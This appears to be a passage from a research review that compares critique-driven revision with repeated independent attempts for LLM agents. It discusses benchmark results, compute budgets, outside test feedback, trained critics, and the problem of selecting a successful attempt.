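Critiques barely changed the share of tasks solved at least once, but increased the share solved every time. They would therefore help little if a user can run three attempts and reliably identify a good one. For users who need each attempt to work, average success rose by about four points, though the interval for the first benchmark includes zero.

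Part of the rise in consistency may come from the design, because the revised attempts carried over the list of checks and lessons from earlier ones, which makes them more alike. For the same average success rate, attempts that tend to succeed or fail together have a higher pass^3 and a lower pass@3. The average score with critiques also barely changed between the first and third attempts, going from 81.7 to 81.3 on WorkBuddy Bench Office and from 91.1 to 91.4 on Claw-Eval.

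Feng and colleagues' comparison doesn't use equal budgets, because their system makes many extra model calls to write and test its criteria. They acknowledge that their records are too incomplete to match the budgets, and they haven't compared the system with repeated sampling on the same compute.

### Where the critique gets its information

The two Terminal-Bench experiments used the same models, tasks and number of attempts. Revision scored 3.0 points lower than independent attempts without tests, and 5.1 points higher on pass@5 with them. A test verdict gives the model information that it couldn't reliably work out from its own trajectory, as Huang and colleagues' experiments on self-correction would predict. Explanations by a stronger model had a similar effect on program repair.

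Outside information helps revision only if the actor is capable enough to use it. In İşcan's tests on very small code models, revising with facts from failed tests did only as well as starting afresh.

Detailed feedback can also make it worthwhile to revise more than the next action. Wang and colleagues tested this on ARC-AGI-3, a set of games whose rules the agent has to discover. The score depends on how many actions the agent needs compared with a human. All versions could take at most 2,000 actions per game.

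| What the agent could revise | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.6 Terra |
|---|---|---|
| Its play only | 43.3 | 21.1 |
| Its play and written notes | 59.3 | 25.9 |
| Its play, notes, tools and other instructions | 77.5 | 38.2 |

Written notes helped both models, but the ability to write tools and other instructions added more. In one game, GPT-5.6 Terra cleared one of six levels with notes alone, and all six after writing tools for comparing symbols on the screen. The experiment showed that some forms of revision use a fixed number of actions better than others. It didn't include independent attempts, so it doesn't show whether revision beats sampling.

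A critic without outside information can also occasionally improve an agent's results on an equal token budget. On ALFWorld, Park and colleagues' SAG appears to have outperformed a plain agent with the same fine-tuning, although its critic's prompt included useful checks that the actor's prompt lacked. The two used about the same number of tokens, so an equal budget would have allowed the plain agent only one attempt, with no repeated sampling.

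### What training the critic might change

None of the losses in Mirzaei's experiment involved a trained critic. Mirzaei cites earlier work in which, at about 7 billion parameters, a model trained to verify answers beat a vote, while an untrained one only matched it. This suggests that much of a verifier's value comes from training, but a verifier scores finished answers, whereas a critic suggests better actions.

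Polezhaev and colleagues' results show what an equal-budget test of a trained critic would have to settle. Their critic raised Qwen3-4B from 21.56% to 46.88% on MuSiQue with supplied passages. If every question had the same chance of success, three independent attempts would include a correct answer 51.7% of the time:

1 − (1 − 0.2156)³ = 0.517

However, that would produce a score of 51.7% only if a selector found the correct answer every time. The questions would also have to be equally difficult, which is unlikely. A realistic score for three attempts would be lower, so the trained critic has a good chance of beating it if its advice takes no more compute than two extra attempts. Training the critic takes additional compute, which matters less the more tasks the critic handles.

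### When a good attempt is hard to recognise

Independent attempts are useful only if something can pick out a successful one. In Li and colleagues' tests on General AgentBench, going from one attempt to four raised the chance that at least one succeeded by about half on average. When the agents chose among their own attempts, their success rate was well below that chance on every kind of task, and it sometimes fell as the number of attempts grew. Using GPT-5 as an outside judge generally worked even less well.

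Revision partly avoids this problem because the agent can submit its latest version. But revising can also replace a correct result with a wrong one, and on Terminal-Bench without tests, the latest version was still slightly worse than the model's choice among independent attempts. When votes or tests can identify a good result with little compute, independent attempts are much harder for a critic to beat.
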